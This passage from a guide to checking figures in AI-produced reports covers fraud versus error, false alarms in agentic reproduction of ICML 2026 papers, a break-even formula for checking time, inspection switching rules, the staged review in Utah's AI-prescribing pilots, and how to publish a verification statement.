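The PCAOB says that finding fraud ordinarily calls for broader consideration than finding an error. One reason is that manipulation casts doubt on everything its producer supplied, including the provenance records and explanations, whereas a mistake is evidence about a script or source. The reviewer can still validly project the number of wrong figures, but that number may matter less than which figures the producer chose to change.

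Suppose a ratio in the report is 22.6, just above the grant threshold, but the register gives 21.6. The reviewer should secure the original logs before asking the producer about the discrepancy. The reviewer should then use registers that the ministry downloads itself to check other figures that someone had a similar reason to change, such as the ratios of all cities near the threshold. Earlier reports from the same producer need checking too, even if they passed.

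The direction of the errors can help distinguish manipulation from mistakes. If ten ratios are wrong and honest mistakes are equally likely to raise or lower each one, the chance that all ten errors favour the cities is about one in 1,000. But a single fault can cause many errors in the same direction. For example, reading last year's number of electric cars makes the ratio too low in every city where the number has grown. The reviewer should therefore treat all the errors from that fault as one piece of evidence.

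Missing evidence can also be a warning sign. When auditors can't check an item, the PCAOB has them consider whether the reason affects their assessment of fraud risk or the integrity of management. Logs missing because a disk failed are less worrying than logs missing only for the cities near the threshold.

### False alarms

Reviewers make mistakes too. In 2026 the AI model and dataset host Hugging Face and the paper discussion site AlphaXiv organised an attempt to reproduce the main claims of papers from ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Coding agents did the work, and Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* gives their instructions. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days, and that automated judging found at least one false or contested claim in 23% of them. Different teams reached conflicting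 results on 242 papers.

Some of the supposed errors were mistakes by the people or agents checking the papers. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) report in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* that the organisers withdrew one finding after discovering that the reproduction had compared runtimes in different units. For example, a reported runtime of 2 minutes matches a rerun that takes 120 seconds, but a program that compares only the numbers will find a sixtyfold difference. In other cases, the papers' authors confirmed the errors and began correcting them.

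Dong and colleagues also tested a way to involve authors earlier, at the STAI-X 2026 conference. For each table and chart in 36 accepted papers, authors filled in a checklist with the code that produced the result, how closely a rerun should match it, and anything outsiders could not reproduce. An AI agent then spent up to 30 minutes on each of 133 tables and charts.

A run's success or failure doesn't show whether a figure is right. In 85 cases the agent's run produced no usable output, but the agent judged that 68 of these needed no action from the authors, for example because the full experiment would take too long. Three of the 48 successful runs did need action, because the output was incomplete or didn't match the paper.

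After human review, the organisers raised 20 issues with the teams behind ten papers. All ten teams updated their code, and two revised their papers. The organisers eventually closed every issue, though nobody had fully reproduced some of the results. For one paper, the agent still reported a calculation as missing after the authors had replied, and a human reviewer found it elsewhere in the code.

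To see how much the checklists mattered, Dong and colleagues had the agent check 39 results from those ten papers again, three times with the authors' answers and three times with a blank checklist. The agent requested action in 58% of the checks with answers and 72% of those without. The answers may have prevented false alarms, but nobody established which requests were justified, so some of the difference could be real problems that the agent missed when it had the answers.

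For one paper, the authors told the agent to assemble a table from saved results, and it did so in every run that included their answers. In one run without those instructions, the agent looked further back and found that the code behind the data used a different threshold from the one in the paper. The agent was inconsistent, asking for action on 22, 25 and 21 of the 39 results in its three runs with the same answers.

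For the charging report, the reviewer could send the producer each disputed figure with the value and source that contradict it, and allow a week for a reply. The producer can explain the original provenance record or point to evidence in the frozen package, but can't replace either. A second person then decides. If the reviewer couldn't verify a figure, the producer has until the end of that week to supply an independent source before the figure counts as wrong.

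The producer's replies remove false alarms but don't reveal missed errors, because the producer has no reason to point out a wrong figure that the reviewer passed. So the reviewer still has to adjust the final error count for the detection rate.

### When checking costs more than it saves

A reviewer who keeps finding no errors will eventually ask whether to check less. Lijo gives a formula for the error rate below which checking a draft costs more time than it saves. It uses three quantities:

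- κ is the average time it takes to find an error if there is one.
- R is the time it takes to repair an error.
- c is the time an error costs later if nobody finds it.

Finding an error saves c − R minutes. If the probability that a draft contains an error is q, the first minute of checking has about a q ÷ κ chance of finding it. That minute is worth spending if

(q ÷ κ) × (c − R) > 1

or, rearranged, if q is above κ ÷ (c − R). This is the *break-even error rate*. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes, repairing it takes ten, and missing it costs 600. The break-even rate is 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%.

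By the exact version of the rule of three, a reviewer must check 352 drafts without finding an error to show with 95% confidence that the true error rate is no higher than the break-even rate. If the reviewer notices only 60% of errors, that rises to about 590 drafts. If a missed error loses 100 hours instead of ten, the break-even rate falls to about 0.08%, and it takes nearly 3,600 drafts without an error to show that checking is unnecessary.

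The rate applies to whole drafts, and Lijo has one-page briefs in mind. At one charging report a month, collecting 352 reports would take 29 years. The formula is more useful for a large group of similar figures, such as those copied from the register, if each figure counts as a draft.

If errors are more common than the break-even rate, the best checking time is κ × ln(q ÷ break-even rate):

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time per draft | Drafts with an error after checking |
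|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

The last column stays the same until checking stops, because a sensible reviewer stops when the remaining risk no longer justifies another minute of checking. Lijo's model therefore predicts that a better AI system saves time but doesn't reduce the errors in the finished work until it is so accurate that nobody needs to check it. Making errors quicker to find, for instance by linking each figure to its source, lowers the break-even rate and reduces the errors that remain.

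The model relies on the strong assumptions that a draft contains at most one important error, that each minute of checking is equally likely to find it if it is still there, and that repairs never introduce another. It also assumes that the reviewer knows the true error rate, counts costs that fall on other people, and decides in advance how long to check each draft. If the reviewer instead stops after finding an error, the share of drafts with an error after checking is 0.60% when the original rate is 30%, and 0.84% when it is 2%. In that case, a better AI system leads to slightly more errors in the finished work. The share also changes with the original error rate if the chance of finding a remaining error varies from minute to minute.

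Lijo's experiment with AI reviewers didn't confirm the prediction about quality, because no errors remained in the briefs that the reviewer checked fully. The prediction applies to work where some errors may remain no matter how long the reviewer looks.

In the model, underestimating the error rate wastes more time than overestimating it. When the true error rate is above 8.5%, a reviewer who believes errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes per draft at first, but loses about 34 minutes overall once the missed errors are dealt with. A reviewer who believes errors are ten times more common than they are loses about seven minutes.

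The formula also leaves out the value of checks as a deterrent to manipulation.

### Tightening and relaxing the checks

Factories have rules for changing the amount of inspection as a supplier's record changes. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (MIL-STD-105E, Z1.4)* sets out those in a US military standard:

| Current inspection | What happens | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 of 5 consecutive batches fail | Tightened |
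| Tightened | 5 consecutive batches pass | Normal |
| Tightened | 5 consecutive batches without returning to normal | Stop inspecting |
| Normal | 10 consecutive batches pass | Reduced |
| Reduced | 1 batch fails | Normal |

A supplier needs ten good batches to earn reduced inspection and can lose it after one bad batch. When the buyer stops inspection under these rules, it accepts no more batches until the supplier has fixed the problem. The international version, described in SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*, is similar but requires a score of at least 30 instead of ten good batches. A later military standard, *MIL-STD-1916*, also requires a supplier to correct the cause of the failures before returning from tightened to normal inspection.

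The ministry could apply these rules to monthly reports. With 300 checks per report and two errors allowed, an agent that gets 0.1% of figures wrong has about a 97% chance of passing ten times in a row. At an error rate of 0.5%, the chance falls to about 12%, and at 1% to about one in 6,000. Ten passes are therefore good evidence that the agent's error rate has been well below the 2% limit. The reviewer might then reduce the random sample to 100 figures a month, but still check every headline figure.

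Utah is using stages in a pilot of AI prescribing that began in October 2026. The company Nolla Health offers adults acne creams and other topical treatments that an AI system chooses from an approved list. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews and approves every prescription before the patient receives it.
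2. In a stage covering 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day.
3. After that, a physician reviews a sample every week.

If the physician finds no wrong prescriptions for the first 100 patients, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3%. If there are still none after 500, it is about 0.6%. The first stage is too small to rule out rare errors. If one prescription in 200 were dangerously wrong, there would be about a 61% chance that none of the first 100 were. Approving prescriptions in advance prevents harm only if the physician notices the error.

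The third stage can still catch a common new problem quickly. If 5% of prescriptions began to contain errors and the physician checked 20 random ones a week, the chance of finding at least one error would be about 64% in the first week and 98% within four weeks.

Completing a fixed number of cases shouldn't be enough to move to the next stage. In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI system from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), while physicians approve every renewal, the system has to show "consistent safety" before it can move to later review and eventually to random sampling. Officials also analyse each disagreement between the AI and a physician, receive monthly reports and can change or cancel the pilot. The letter gives no numerical threshold for consistent safety. Eleven of the state medical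 board's 14 members had recommended suspending the pilot, but officials refused because physicians were still reviewing every renewal.

### When to start counting again

A good record reflects the whole process that produced it, including the model, the instructions, the software and the data. A new model may write better code but misread a register that the old one handled correctly. Changing even one sentence in a prompt can matter, as it did for Lijo's AI reviewer.

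Suppose the reviewer has checked 3,000 figures over ten months and found no errors, so the upper bound on the error rate for those months is about 0.1%. The agent's developer then releases a new model, and the reviewer checks 25 figures in the next report and finds no errors. Only those 25 checks cover the new model, so the upper bound on its error rate is about 11%. Adding them to the old 3,000 would make the bound seem to stay at 0.1%.

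The reviewer should return to normal inspection and start a new count after any change that could affect the figures. Such changes include a new prompt, model version or data source, but not a corrected spelling mistake in a heading. The provenance records should include the exact model version, because a provider may update a model without changing its product name. The agent can also process the same ten old cities every month, so that a program can compare the new results with ones the reviewer has already verified.

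Utah's contract with Nolla Health (Utah Department of Commerce, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) requires written approval signed by all parties for any change to the agreed methods and safety protocols. A ministry could put a similar clause in its contracts so that it learns of changes before the next report arrives.

### What to publish beside the figures

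"Independently checked" could mean that somebody checked all 10,000 figures or only three. Readers can judge the check for themselves if the report includes a statement like this one, for a corrected version of the charging report:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Population | 10,000 figures in version 2, frozen on 14 April 2026 |
| Sampling method | All 50 headline figures, and 250 of the other 9,950 drawn at random after the freeze |
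| Number checked | 300 |
| Errors found | None. Version 1 failed with three errors in 300 random checks, which led to 72 corrections |
| Reviewer detection rate | 80%, from 96 of 120 seeded errors (95% confidence interval 72% to 87%) |
| Upper bound | 1.5% of the 9,950 ordinary figures, or about 150, at 95% confidence if the detection rate is 80% |

The statement should also define what counts as a wrong figure, including the tolerance, and give the number of figures that nobody could verify. Publishing the random seed and the list of checked figures lets others repeat the check. If the statement leaves out the failure of version 1, readers won't know that the report had more than one chance to pass.

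The report may have no errors, so an upper bound of 1.5% doesn't mean that it is 98.5% accurate. Using the low end of the detection rate's interval would raise the bound to about 1.7%, still within the ministry's limit of 2%.

The headline figures need a separate sentence because the upper bound doesn't cover them. A reviewer who detects 80% of errors has a 20% chance of missing a single wrong headline figure and, if the misses are independent, a 4% chance of missing both when two are wrong. The ministry can therefore be fairly confident that at most one is wrong, but a city that narrowly fails to qualify for a grant has good reason to ask for a second check of its ratio.
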